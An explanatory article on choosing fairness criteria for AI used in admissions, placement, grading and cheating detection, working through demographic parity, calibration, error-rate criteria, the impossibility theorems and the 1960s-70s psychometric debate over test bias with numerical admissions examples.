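# Choosing fairness criteria for AI that makes high-stakes educational decisions

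## What do these systems decide, and what would make them fair?

Algorithmic fairness in education is the study of whether software that helps make decisions about students treats them justly, both as individuals and as members of groups such as women, ethnic minorities or students from poor families. The software usually predicts something, such as how likely an applicant is to graduate or how likely it is that someone copied an essay. A person or a rule then turns the prediction into a decision. Computer scientists and statisticians have proposed several definitions of fairness for such systems. Each sounds reasonable alone, but a system that predicts imperfectly usually cannot meet all of them when the groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs. An institution therefore has to choose among them, and a sensible choice depends on what it is deciding.

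### Four kinds of decision

Universities have a limited number of places, so if admissions software ranks one applicant too high, another loses a seat. Carapezza (2026) reported in *With little oversight, colleges are using AI to handle admissions work* that colleges already use AI to sort and evaluate applicants.

Placement and early-warning systems make decisions that are less final, about a student's course level or the help they receive. A college may use a model to decide whether a new student starts in remedial or standard mathematics, or to identify students at risk of dropping out so that an adviser can call them. Staff time limits how much help there is, but in principle the college can later move a misplaced student or call one it missed.

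A grade certifies that a student has reached a standard. Software can assign grades by marking essays or by calculating results for exams that nobody sat, as happened in England in 2020. In theory, everyone who reaches the standard could receive the grade, so students need not compete for it. But the employer or university that later reads the grade cannot see how it was decided.

Proctoring software, which monitors people taking exams, and detectors of plagiarism or AI-written text produce accusations, or at least grounds for them. An honest student gains nothing directly from these systems, and her best outcome is not being flagged.

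Annex III of the EU AI Act, which lists high-risk uses of AI, divides education in nearly the same way. It covers systems used to decide admission, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education suits a person, and detect prohibited behaviour during tests. According to a recital of the Act, these uses count as high-risk because they may determine the course of a person's education and working life.

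The categories overlap in practice. In *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage*, Anderson (2026), who teaches first-generation, low-income college applicants, asks admissions offices to disclose how they check essays for AI-written text. An office that runs such a check makes an accusation while allocating a place, and the applicant may never learn which of the two went wrong. Disclosure is also among the concerns in a report by the organisation Student Defense, which Sanchez (2026) summarised in September in *Student Protections Haven’t Kept Up With Higher Ed’s Adoption of AI*.

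### Scores, thresholds and base rates

*Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (Kizilcec and Lee, 2020) also uses admissions to show how such a system is built. The institution gathers what it knew about past students when they applied (school grades, test results, perhaps features of the essay) and an outcome it cares about, such as whether they graduated on time. A learning algorithm finds a relationship between the two. For each new applicant, the resulting model produces a **score**, typically a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance of the outcome.

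To turn scores into decisions, someone has to set a **threshold**, the score at which the decision changes. Admissions officers might read every file with its score beside it, read only the files above a threshold, or let the threshold alone determine who is admitted. Where capacity is limited, the number of places determines the threshold. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018), in *Aequitas*, a toolkit for auditing models for bias, describe the usual procedure, which is to rank everyone by score and take the top *k*, so that the *k*th person's score becomes the threshold. A university with 500 places gets a threshold this way even if no one thinks of it as one. A plagiarism checker has no such limit on how many students it can flag, so the vendor or the institution has to choose the threshold.

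The **base rate** is the share of a group that truly has the outcome being predicted. In education, the outcome data deserve more suspicion than they usually get. College grades are a common stand-in for success, and Kizilcec and Lee point out that biased grading and unequal access to learning resources can both lower the grades of disadvantaged students. A model trained on those grades learns the effects of both. For many people, there is no outcome data at all. A university never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) discusses this problem as **selective labels**, meaning that outcomes exist only for people whom the earlier decision let through. Cheating is even harder to observe, since often only the student knows whether it happened.

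The definitions are easier to see if we set those problems aside. Suppose 2,000 people apply to a university, 1,000 from each of two groups, and a model scores each applicant's chance of completing the degree as either 0.8 or 0.3. The scores are right on average in both groups, meaning that 80% of the applicants with a score of 0.8 would complete the degree, and 30% of those with a score of 0.3 would.

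| | Applicants at 0.8 | Of these, would succeed | Applicants at 0.3 | Of these, would succeed | Total who would succeed | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (1,000) | 600 | 480 | 400 | 120 | 600 | 60% |
| Group B (1,000) | 200 | 160 | 800 | 240 | 400 | 40% |

The base rate is 60% in group A and 40% in group B. The table doesn't show why the rates differ. The gap might come from worse schools, money trouble during the degree, or a university that serves one group badly. Mitchell and colleagues make the general point that even perfectly accurate data can record injustice.

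Once there is a threshold, every person falls into one of four cells.

| | Selected or flagged | Not selected or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Has the outcome | True positive | False negative |
| Does not have it | False positive | True negative |

The **false positive rate** is the share of people *without* the outcome whom the system wrongly flags as having it. The **false negative rate** is the share of people *with* the outcome whom the system misses. It is easy to confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong, but the two can be very different. A cheating detector with a false positive rate of 1% would flag 10 of 1,000 honest students. If it also catches 15 of 20 cheats, 10 of its 25 flags, or 40%, are wrong. If it instead catches 150 of 200 cheats, its error rates are the same, but only about 6% of its flags are wrong because the base rate of cheating is higher.

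### Six definitions of fairness

Let G stand for a person's group and S for the score. D = 1 means that the system selects or flags the person, and Y = 1 means that the person truly has the outcome. The vertical bar reads "given", so P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability of selection for someone in group A. None of the six definitions depends on whether the software has access to a student's group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that removing the group field does little by itself, because a model can often reconstruct group membership from the other features.

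**Demographic parity** means that the system selects or flags the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Kizilcec and Lee illustrate parity with a dropout model for 100 male and 80 female students. Parity holds if the model flags 30 of the men and 24 of the women, 30% of each. It does not depend on whether those students would really have dropped out. This is the usual complaint about the definition, but in some settings it is an advantage. Mitchell and colleagues note that applicants generally prefer to be admitted whatever the prediction, so one can assess how a university distributes that benefit without considering who would have graduated. (This is debatable, since a student who enrols and drops out may leave with debts.) They add that a criterion based on outcome data is a weak safeguard when the data are poor or when the gap in outcomes is itself the injustice.

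Hardt and colleagues, repeating an earlier criticism, consider demographic parity seriously flawed. A university could satisfy it by admitting well-qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it admitted the same percentage of each group. This can happen without malice, because a model with little data on one group may choose badly among its applicants. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ between groups. In the example above, such a predictor would admit 60% of group A and 40% of group B.

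**Calibration** concerns the score itself. Among people with the same score, the same share in each group turns out to have the outcome, and that share matches the score:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

This is the strong version of calibration, from *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016). *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a weaker version, which drops the final "= s" and requires only that the success rate at each score be the same across groups. If 60% of applicants who score 0.8 succeed in both groups, the score meets the weaker version but not the strong one. Kleinberg and colleagues want calibration because, without it, the same score means different things for different groups, which gives whoever reads the scores an incentive to treat two people with equal scores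 differently because of their group. The applicants in the table satisfy the strong version by construction.

**Predictive parity** asks the same thing about the decision. Among people selected or flagged, the same share in each group is selected or flagged correctly:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

In Kizilcec and Lee's illustration, the model flags 30 men and 35 women, and 60% of each group drop out, so a flag implies the same risk for both. This criterion resembles calibration, but Chouldechova shows that a calibrated score can fail it. Suppose everyone above the threshold scores either 0.6 or 0.9. If most of the selected people in one group score 0.9 and most in the other score 0.6, the first group's selected members will succeed more often, even though every score is accurate.

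Predictive parity can also hold in a plainly unfair system. Kizilcec and Lee imagine a course in which 25% of men and 50% of women drop out. A model flags every man, so a quarter of its flags on men are correct. It also flags a handful of women, a quarter of whom drop out. The model satisfies predictive parity, yet all the men get extra help and nearly all the struggling women get none. The example is contrived, since the model has to pick out struggling women less accurately than random selection would, but it shows how little predictive parity requires for people the system doesn't flag.

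**Equal error rates**, also called equalized odds, means that the false positive and false negative rates are the same in each group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = B)

A dropout model meets this criterion if, for example, it identifies 60% of future dropouts and wrongly flags 20% of the students who would have stayed, with the same rates for men and women. A perfect predictor always meets it. Hardt and colleagues, who introduced the name, consider this an advantage because the way to meet the criterion is then to predict better for everyone.

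**Equal opportunity**, from the same paper, keeps half of that. Among people who would succeed, the same share of each group is selected:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

This amounts to equal false negative rates. It does not constrain decisions about applicants who would fail, so a university could admit many of them from one group and few from the other while still meeting it.

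Mitchell and colleagues distinguish these criteria by how they group people. Error rates group people by what they are or will do, which matches the student's question: *I would have graduated, so what were my chances of getting in?* Predictive parity groups people by the decision they received, which suits the admissions office because it has only the prediction when it decides. Both views are reasonable, and they differ because the two measures divide by different totals.

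**Individual fairness** drops the comparison of group averages and requires that people who are alike in the respects that matter to the decision receive like treatment. The formal version comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, with university admission as an opening example. It needs a measure of distance, d, between any two people for the task at hand. If X stands for what the university knows about a person, then for a yes-or-no decision and any two applicants x and x′:

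|P(D = 1 | X = x) − P(D = 1 | X = x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

Two applicants at a distance of 0.1 may differ by at most ten percentage points in their chance of admission. A hard cutoff breaks this rule because the chance jumps from 0 to 1 between two nearly identical applicants. For that reason, Dwork and colleagues let the system decide partly at random. A lottery also satisfies the rule, since it gives everyone the same odds. Kizilcec and Lee would call admission by random number generator unbiased but still unfair, because the process is arbitrary and nobody is accountable for it.

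The hard part is defining the distance d, where most of the disagreement about fair admissions remains. An applicant with middling grades from a struggling school could be judged similar to one with middling grades from an excellent school, or to one with top grades from that excellent school. Dwork and colleagues want the measure to be public and open to revision, and expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose it. They concede that finding one is among the most challenging parts of their scheme.

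### Which error hurts the student

In statistics, a "positive" is a case the system picks out, whether that is good or bad for the person. An applicant wants to be a positive, but a student whose exam recording goes through a cheating detector does not. Chouldechova notes the same ambiguity in criminal justice, where a "high-risk" score can bring a harsher penalty in one programme and extra support in another.

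Saleiro and colleagues turn this into a rule of thumb. When the intervention helps people, compare the groups on false negatives, the people wrongly left out. When it punishes them, compare false positives, using both the false positive rate and the share of flags that are wrong. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) carries the rule over to decisions made with language models. For education it comes out roughly like this:

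| Decision | What the system predicts | What a positive brings | The error that hurts the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Success in the degree | A place | False negative |
| Placement | Success in the standard course | Direct entry to it | False negative |
| Early warning | Dropping out | Advice or tutoring | Mostly false negative |
| Grade | Reaching the standard | A certificate | False negative |
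| Cheating detection | Cheating | An accusation | False positive |

In the placement row, which error is harmful depends on how the prediction is worded. If the college's model predicts *failure* in the standard course instead of success, a positive sends the student to remedial classes, and the harmful error becomes a false positive, although nothing has changed for the student. Early warning is less clear-cut than the rule suggests, because a false positive may do more than prompt an unneeded call from an adviser. Kizilcec and Lee warn that instructors may expect less of a flagged student and treat her accordingly, so that her work suffers. Extra false positives among women would then hurt women, even though the college meant the flag to help.

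Hardt and colleagues defined equal opportunity for cases where Y = 1 is the desirable outcome, such as repaying a loan. If an auditor applied the same formula to a plagiarism checker, with Y = 1 for plagiarism, the audit would test whether the checker catches the same share of plagiarists in each group. Protecting honest students requires a different test, equal false positive rates, which means that among students who wrote their own work, the checker flags the same share of each group.

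## Why can the criteria not all be met at once?

Suppose the university in the earlier example has 800 places for its 2,000 applicants. A single threshold between the model's two scores, 0.3 and 0.8, fills exactly 800 places, with 600 people from group A and 200 from group B. Of the students admitted, 640 complete the degree, and no other rule based on these scores would produce more graduates. The success rate among admitted students is 80% in both groups, so the rule satisfies predictive parity.

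The threshold looks much worse to capable applicants, meaning those who would complete the degree. It admits 480 of the 600 in A (80%) but only 160 of the 400 in B (40%). The false positive rates also differ. Among applicants who would not finish, 30% in A get a place, compared with 6.7% in B.

The university could aim for demographic parity instead and admit 400 people from each group. It would take 400 of the 600 high scorers in A, and 320 of them would graduate. B has only 200 high scorers, so the university would also have to take 200 people who scored 0.3, and only 220 of the 400 would graduate. The graduation rate among admitted students would be 80% in A and 55% in B, and the total number of graduates would fall from 640 to 540. Equal opportunity leads to almost the same result, with 408 places for A and 392 for B.

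Under equal opportunity, the false positive rates still differ, at 20% in group A and 29% in group B. To equalize those as well, the university would have to select less accurately in group A, because with this number of places the scores sort A's applicants better than B's. It would admit 45 applicants from A who scored 0.3 while rejecting 219 from A who scored 0.8.

| Rule | Admitted (A, B) | Success among admitted (A, B) | Capable applicants admitted (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) | Graduates |
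|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 600, 200 | 80%, 80% | 80%, 40% | 30%, 6.7% | 640 |
| Demographic parity | 400, 400 | 80%, 55% | 53%, 55% | 20%, 30% | 540 |
| Equal opportunity | 408, 392 | 80%, 56% | 54%, 54% | 20%, 29% | 544 |
| Equal error rates | 426, 374 | 75%, 57% | 53%, 53% | 27%, 27% | 530 |

The figures are averages because the university picks at random among people with the same score. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal error rates lead to similar admissions here, but all three conflict sharply with predictive parity.

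### The arithmetic behind the conflict

Chouldechova found an identity that explains why no cleverer rule would fix this. Take any group and any yes-or-no rule. Let p be the base rate, FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV the share of selected people who really have the outcome (the "positive predictive value"). As a share of the whole group, the rule selects p(1 − FNR) correctly. For every correct selection it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong selections by the share of the group without the outcome, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

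FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

With one threshold, this comes to 0.6/0.4 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.30 for group A and 0.4/0.6 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.4 = 0.067 for group B, matching the table. If a better model gave B the same PPV and false negative rate as A, B's false positive rate would have to be 0.4/0.6 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.13, less than half of A's. When base rates differ, a rule can have both predictive parity and equal error rates only if it makes no wrong selections.

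Researchers on educational tests had found versions of this conflict by the 1970s, but the modern results came from a dispute about criminal justice. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The developer replied that the score satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova confirmed both findings for the usual cutoffs. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so predictive parity made some gap in error rates unavoidable.

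Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar theorem about the scores themselves, without a threshold. Their conditions are calibration within each group and "balance", which means that applicants who would finish have the same average score in both groups, and so do applicants who would not. A score can meet all of these conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

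The proof is short. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let y be the average score of the group's capable applicants and x the average score of the rest. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p

Balance requires the same x and y in both groups, so one pair of numbers has to satisfy the equation for both base rates. With p = 0.6 and p = 0.4, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. The example doesn't meet balance, because capable applicants average 0.70 in A and 0.50 in B, and the others average 0.45 and 0.33. If the base rates are equal, both groups have the same equation, which has many solutions, including a useless one that gives everyone the base rate as a score. The proof doesn't depend on software, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that human decision-makers face the same constraint.

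When base rates differ, a calibrated score can't have the same average in both groups, so calibration also conflicts with demographic parity. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) proved more generally that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration.

That result applies to whole scores and does not always hold for a single decision. If the university had only 400 places, it could satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity by admitting 200 high scorers from each group. But it would turn away 400 people from A with the same score as those it admitted, and a capable applicant's chance of admission would be 27% in A and 40% in B.

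### How far near-equality helps

A university does not need its error rates to match exactly, but Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. A score can nearly meet all their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) likewise found in *On Fairness and Calibration* that the impossibility weakens smoothly as the conditions loosen. Neither result settles whether a tolerance of, say, five percentage points is enough to be useful.

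Matsui Smola and Smola give a lower bound on how far a model must fall short of demographic parity and equal error rates combined. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates must be at least the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between a group's true and false positive rates. (The true positive rate is the share of capable applicants who get in.) Under the equal-error rule in the table, that difference is 26 points and the base rates are 20 points apart, so the minimum is 5.2 points. The actual gap in admission rates is also 5.2 points (42.6% minus 37.4%). The conflict between the two criteria is fairly small in this example, partly because the model isn't very good at telling applicants apart.

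Predictive parity is harder to meet alongside the other criteria. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) studied how often a rule could come close to equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and predictive parity together. They found many combinations of rates that met all three to within five percentage points, provided the base rates were less than about 20 percentage points apart. They then searched five real datasets for sets of people whose selection would satisfy the criteria. Only three of the 32 pairings of an outcome with a characteristic such as sex had no solution for any number of places.

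Two of Bell and colleagues' results from Ukrainian school-leaving exams show how much the data matter. For mathematics, the base rate of the outcome was 40% among rural students and 28% among urban students, and solutions existed when the rule selected anywhere from 5% to 90% of students. For German, the base rates were 27% and 9%, and there was no solution. Bell and colleagues found that the problem is easier when base rates are closer to 50%. Having fewer places also makes it easier, because a calibrated model that selects fewer people is wrong about a smaller share of them.

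This result is encouraging, but it shows only that such selections exist. The search used the students' actual outcomes, which an admissions office doesn't have. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that would make these selections from application data. A five-point tolerance can also matter a good deal to the people affected, since in a group with 400 capable applicants it amounts to 20 places.

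Another way around the theorem is to apply calibration to the score and equal error rates to the decision, as Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) do in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*. This can work even in the admissions example. The university could take the equal-error rule and give everyone it plans to admit from A a score of 0.75 and everyone it plans to reject a score of 0.49. In B the scores would be 0.57 and 0.30. These scores are calibrated for both groups, and a common threshold of 0.5 produces equal error rates. However, the university discards information about A's applicants to produce these scores, and it still ends up with 530 graduates. Predictive parity also fails, since 75% of A's admitted students succeed, compared with 57% of B's.

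Small errors in calibration still allow approximate predictive parity. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) presents a method for making decisions that satisfy predictive parity, both among the people selected and among those rejected. If the scores are off by at most three points in either group, the resulting gaps between groups are at most six points.

### A budget for unfairness

The impossibility theorems rule out perfection without measuring what remains. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, supply a measure. They assume that a score is calibrated for all applicants taken together, though perhaps not within each group. For a yes-or-no outcome, they prove that

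imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × [P(A | success) − P(A | failure)]

Imbalance is the gap between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome, summed over both outcomes. Miscalibration is the gap between the groups' success rates among people with the same score, summed over all scores. Both sums give more weight to gaps where there are many people and both groups are well represented. The mean squared error measures inaccuracy, and the bracketed term measures how much more common group A is among people who succeed than among people who fail. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

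In the example, the mean squared error is 0.19, and group A makes up 60% of the successes and 40% of the failures, so the budget is 0.19 × 0.2 = 0.038. The scores are calibrated in both groups, so imbalance accounts for all of it. The groups' average scores differ by 0.20 among capable applicants and by 0.117 among the others. Each gap has a weight of 0.12 (half of all applicants, times 0.6, times 0.4), and 0.12 × (0.20 + 0.117) = 0.038.

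The identity also holds for decisions if we treat "admitted" and "rejected" as two scores. With one threshold, the budget stays at 0.038. Under demographic parity, it rises to 0.046 because the decisions now predict success less accurately. Miscalibration contributes 0.050 and imbalance contributes −0.004, which is negative because the error rates now slightly favour B.

This adds to the older theorems by giving the size of the problem for any particular model and by separating changes that move unfairness around from changes that reduce it. An adjustment that doesn't change accuracy can only reduce imbalance by increasing miscalibration, or the reverse. Elzayn and Goldin tried standard fairness tools on COMPAS data and found that methods that improved one measure tended to worsen another and increase the total. They conclude that accuracy and fairness go together, at least for this kind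 of prediction.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The budget is a net figure, so opposite gaps cancel, as Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge, and its weights come from the make-up of the population and have no moral basis. Its two parts can also harm different people. With one threshold, the burden falls on capable applicants in B, who get lower scores than equally capable applicants in A. Under demographic parity, it falls mostly on applicants in A, who need better prospects than applicants in B to get in. A university could reasonably accept a larger total to shift the burden from one group to the other.

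The identity for yes-or-no outcomes doesn't carry over directly to predictions such as a student's grade average. Elzayn and Goldin construct a case in which an imperfect score is both calibrated and balanced even though the groups' average outcomes differ. In their case, outcomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the model knows only whether a person is in the upper or lower half, and group membership depends only on that half. Real grades will rarely fit these conditions, but predicting a grade rather than a pass does leave slightly more room to meet both criteria.

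### Are unequal error rates unfair in themselves?

The philosopher Robert Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that unequal error rates are no sign of unfairness, because they can arise when everyone faces the same standard. On this view, the gap between 80% and 40% in the example does not show an injustice to capable applicants in group B, even though it looks like one.

Long's illustration is a caving trip that is unsafe for people over six feet tall. The organisers don't know anyone's height, so they predict it from stride length, which we can suppose works equally well for men and women. They exclude everyone with a long stride. This wrongly excludes 40 of the 80 men who are short enough to go safely (50%), but only 20 of the 100 women who are (20%). Yet a man and a woman with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall, and the organisers treat them the same. To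 make the rates equal, the organisers would have to exclude some women while admitting men with the same stride.

The admissions example has the same structure. Of B's 400 capable applicants, 240 have a score of 0.3, compared with 120 of A's 600. The gap in error rates comes from how each group's scores are distributed, and the university can close it only by admitting people from B over people from A with better prospects. Long thinks a fair procedure sets the threshold by properly weighing the harm of each kind of mistake, then applies the same threshold to everyone.

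Error rates depend on how well the score distinguishes people within a group, as well as on the group's base rate. Long therefore overstates when he claims that, with a calibrated score and one threshold, the group with the higher base rate always has the higher false positive rate. If the model could instead identify A's 600 capable applicants with certainty, A would still have the higher base rate, but its false positive rate would be zero and B's would still be 6.7%.

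So defenders of equal error rates can reply that many capable people in B may score 0.3 because their applications contain little evidence of what they can do. Kizilcec and Lee mention grades from Advanced Placement courses, which many students in poor US school districts can't take. A model with almost no information about such students can give all of them their group's average score and still be perfectly calibrated. Long is right that a gap in error rates doesn't prove that anyone applied a double standard. But the gap may be the only visible sign that a model is failing to identify talented people in one group, so the university has reason to investigate it before dismissing it.

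### Does a calibrated score mean the same for everyone?

Defenders of calibration often say that it makes a score "mean the same thing" whoever receives it. Hu (2024) objects in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that calibration can't do this for individuals, because each person belongs to many groups.

Hu imagines Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8. Among people with that score, 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women, and 70% of 20-year-old white women have the predicted outcome. The score is calibrated by race and by age, but Emily's own chance is still unclear. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person's probability depends on which group we count them in, and calibration within a group doesn't establish that the group is the right one to use.

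The obvious response is to check more groups. Computer scientists have developed "multicalibration", which calibrates scores across many overlapping subgroups. Hu grants that this can improve accuracy, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated in *every* group, since one can always define a group made up of the people it got wrong. Adding more criteria has a similar limit. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of group comparisons and still fail some further one. (Many of those further comparisons would matter to nobody, so this is a reason to choose criteria carefully rather than to despair of them.)

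Others might reply that calibration was only ever meant to hold for group averages. Hu thinks this is little comfort to the person with the score. Hu also thinks it doesn't help to say that miscalibration treats people unfairly *because of* their group. A model combines many features of a person, and no group statistic can show which of her group memberships explains her treatment.

A better reply is that a university choosing an admissions policy needs to know whether its threshold is stricter for one group than another, not what Emily's true chance is. If people in B with a score of 0.3 succeeded half the time, the university would be holding them to a harsher standard than it intended, and it could correct the score. Hu allows for this use of calibration as a diagnostic. The university still needs reasons from outside the statistics to decide which groups to check.

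The objection doesn't favour equal error rates either, because Hu's argument applies to any group statistic offered as a guarantee to individuals. With one threshold, capable applicants in B had a 40% chance of admission on average, but no individual had a 40% chance, because the 160 who scored 0.8 were certain to get in and the 240 who scored 0.3 had no chance.

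## How did educational testing come to define fairness as equal prediction?

Researchers in psychometrics, the study of educational and psychological tests, argued over most of these criteria between 1966 and 1976. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 had outlawed discrimination by employers and by universities that receive federal money, and people soon asked whether admissions and hiring tests broke the new law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) compares the definitions of fairness from that decade with those in machine learning and finds that several are mathematically identical. The definition that lasted in testing practice is that a test is fair if a given score predicts the same outcome in every group.

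### Cleary's regression lines

T. Anne Cleary worked at Educational Testing Service (ETS), which developed the SAT, an admissions test that many US colleges use. Her method starts with a regression line, the straight line that best predicts one quantity from another, in this case college grades from SAT scores. If Y is a student's grade average and S the score, the test is unbiased when the same a and b work for every group g:

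E(Y | S = s, G = g) = a + b × s

A test is biased against a group if a regression line shared by all groups consistently predicts lower grades than the group's members go on to earn. In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) considered "unfair" a natural word for this case. If the predictions are consistently too high, the test is biased in the group's favour.

Cleary ended up with data from only three colleges, because most colleges kept no record of race and some that described themselves as integrated had too few Black students to analyse. At the first, which had about 5,000 male students, two people classified students by race from identification photographs and a third settled disagreements. A list from the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, served as a check. Cleary compared the Black students there with a random sample of white students and with white students matched on curriculum and year.

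At the two eastern colleges, she found no significant difference between the regression lines. At the third, in the Southwest, the lines differed, but the common line predicted higher grades for Black students than they actually earned. In the report's summary, she warned against drawing general conclusions from three colleges. In *Test Bias*, Temp (1971) then made the same comparison at 13 institutions, looking particularly for predictions that were too low for Black students.

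Cleary's check shows no bias in the admissions example, because the scores are equally accurate in both groups and one line fits everyone. The check resembles the weaker version of calibration, except that calibration has to hold at every score and a line captures only the overall pattern. A university that admits the people with the best predictions is using the single threshold, so it admits 600 people from group A and 200 from group B.

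### The rival rules

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test can predict equally well for two groups and still lead a college to reject a larger share of one group's capable applicants. He proposed that a college admit people from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. If 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B would succeed, a college with 800 places would admit 480 from A and 320 from B. The number admitted from each group would then be 80% of the number who would succeed.

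Thorndike's rule compares only totals, so it doesn't require the university to admit the people who would succeed. A lottery within each group would satisfy it. Even if the university takes the highest scorers first, 64% of A's capable applicants get in, compared with 49% of B's.

Nancy Cole of American College Testing argued in *Bias in Selection* that people who would succeed should have the same probability of selection whichever group they belong to. This criterion is now called equal opportunity, and Hardt and colleagues reintroduced it in 2016. In the example, it results in 408 admissions from A and 392 from B.

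Cole also tested the rules on invented data, with 100 minority and 400 majority applicants for 100 places. In one case, both groups had the same regression line, but minority applicants had lower average scores and a lower success rate, about 31% against 50%. Selecting the applicants with the best predictions admitted 4.5% of the minority group, compared with 13.3% under Thorndike's rule and 16.4% under Cole's. In another case, the minority group had a lower and flatter regression line, and selecting the best predictions admitted no minority applicants, although 15.9% of them could have succeeded.

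Cole mainly argued that the institution should bear the consequences of a poor test. When a test predicts badly for one group, the predictions for its members cluster near the group's average, so few of them reach a high cutoff. Cole thought the institution should admit more people from that group until it found a better test. In her examples, this lowered the overall success rate from 88% to 81% in one case and from 81% to 75% in another. But the overall rate can understate the harm to some students. In the admissions example, only 56% of the people admitted from group B would graduate under Cole's rule.

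Richard Darlington had already shown in 1971 why such rules conflict. He wrote each one as a condition on the correlation between group and score, r(G,S). This should equal:

- r(G,Y) / r(S,Y) under Cleary's definition
- r(G,Y) under Thorndike's
- r(G,Y) × r(S,Y) under a third definition, which Cole later recognised as matching hers
- 0 under a fourth, which is roughly demographic parity

If the correlation between group and outcome is 0.2 and the correlation between score and outcome is 0.5, the four conditions require the correlation between group and score to be 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The first three agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the groups have the same outcomes, which are the two exceptions in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. Hutchinson and Mitchell add that Darlington's translations hold only for normally distributed data. The formulas also imply, oddly, that the worse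 a test predicts, the more strongly its scores must correlate with group membership to count as unbiased under Cleary's definition.

Thorndike's rule is a compromise between Cleary's and Cole's. In the example, it gives A 480 places, between the 600 and 408 given by the other two rules. Darlington doubted that a compromise would please anyone, because psychometricians were "not in the habit of agreeing on important definitions or theorems by compromise". He preferred to settle the value question directly. A college would decide how many grade points it was willing to give up to admit someone from a disadvantaged group, then adjust the predictions by that amount.

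Robert Linn described predictive parity in 1973, and Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick described equal error rates in 1976, but none of them recommended the rule they described. The table shows the result of applying each rule to the 800 places. Where a rule allows more than one selection, the highest scorers are chosen.

| Rule | What must match across groups | Modern name | Admitted (A, B) | Graduates |
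|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary | Predicted outcome at a given score | Calibration, roughly | 600, 200 | 640 |
| Linn | Success rate among those admitted | Predictive parity | 600, 200 | 640 |
| Thorndike | Number admitted relative to number who would succeed | None | 480, 320 | 580 |
| Cole | Chance of admission for those who would succeed | Equal opportunity | 408, 392 | 544 |
| Petersen and Novick | Both error rates | Equal error rates | 426, 374 | 530 |

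### Petersen and Novick ask for the values

The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted its whole March 1976 issue to this dispute. In the lead article, Petersen and Novick argued that several of the rules contradict themselves. Camilli (2006) explains in *Test fairness* that the same reasoning leads to different cutoffs depending on whether a rule starts from the people who would succeed or those who would fail.

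If admissions should be proportional to successes, rejections should presumably be proportional to failures. In the example, 400 applicants from A and 600 from B would fail, so the university would make its 1,200 rejections in that ratio, 480 from A and 720 from B. It would then admit 520 people from A and 280 from B, instead of 480 and 320. Admissions under Cole's rule also change, from 408 and 392 to 460 and 340, if the university equalizes the chance of rejection among people who would fail, but the single threshold stays the same.

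Cole can reasonably reply that turning away someone who would have graduated is a different wrong from admitting someone who won't, and that a university may care more about the first. Petersen and Novick also rejected equal error rates, because they thought these required equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this was a mistake. In the table, 426 and 374 places equalize both error rates even though the base rates differ.

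Petersen and Novick wanted colleges to state their values as numbers. A college would assign a utility to each of the four possible outcomes (admitting or rejecting an applicant who would succeed, and admitting or rejecting one who would fail), giving extra weight to outcomes that reduce disadvantage. It would then choose the cutoffs with the highest expected total utility. Petersen worked out the mathematics in *An Expected Utility Model for “Optimal” Selection* (1976).

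A university that cares only about graduates, but values some more than others, should prefer an applicant from B with a score of 0.3 to one from A with 0.8 only if it values a graduate from B more than 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, times as much as a graduate from A. Thorndike's rule, Cole's rule and demographic parity all lead to that choice without making the relative values explicit. Anyone who defends these rules has to accept those values or explain what matters besides graduates.

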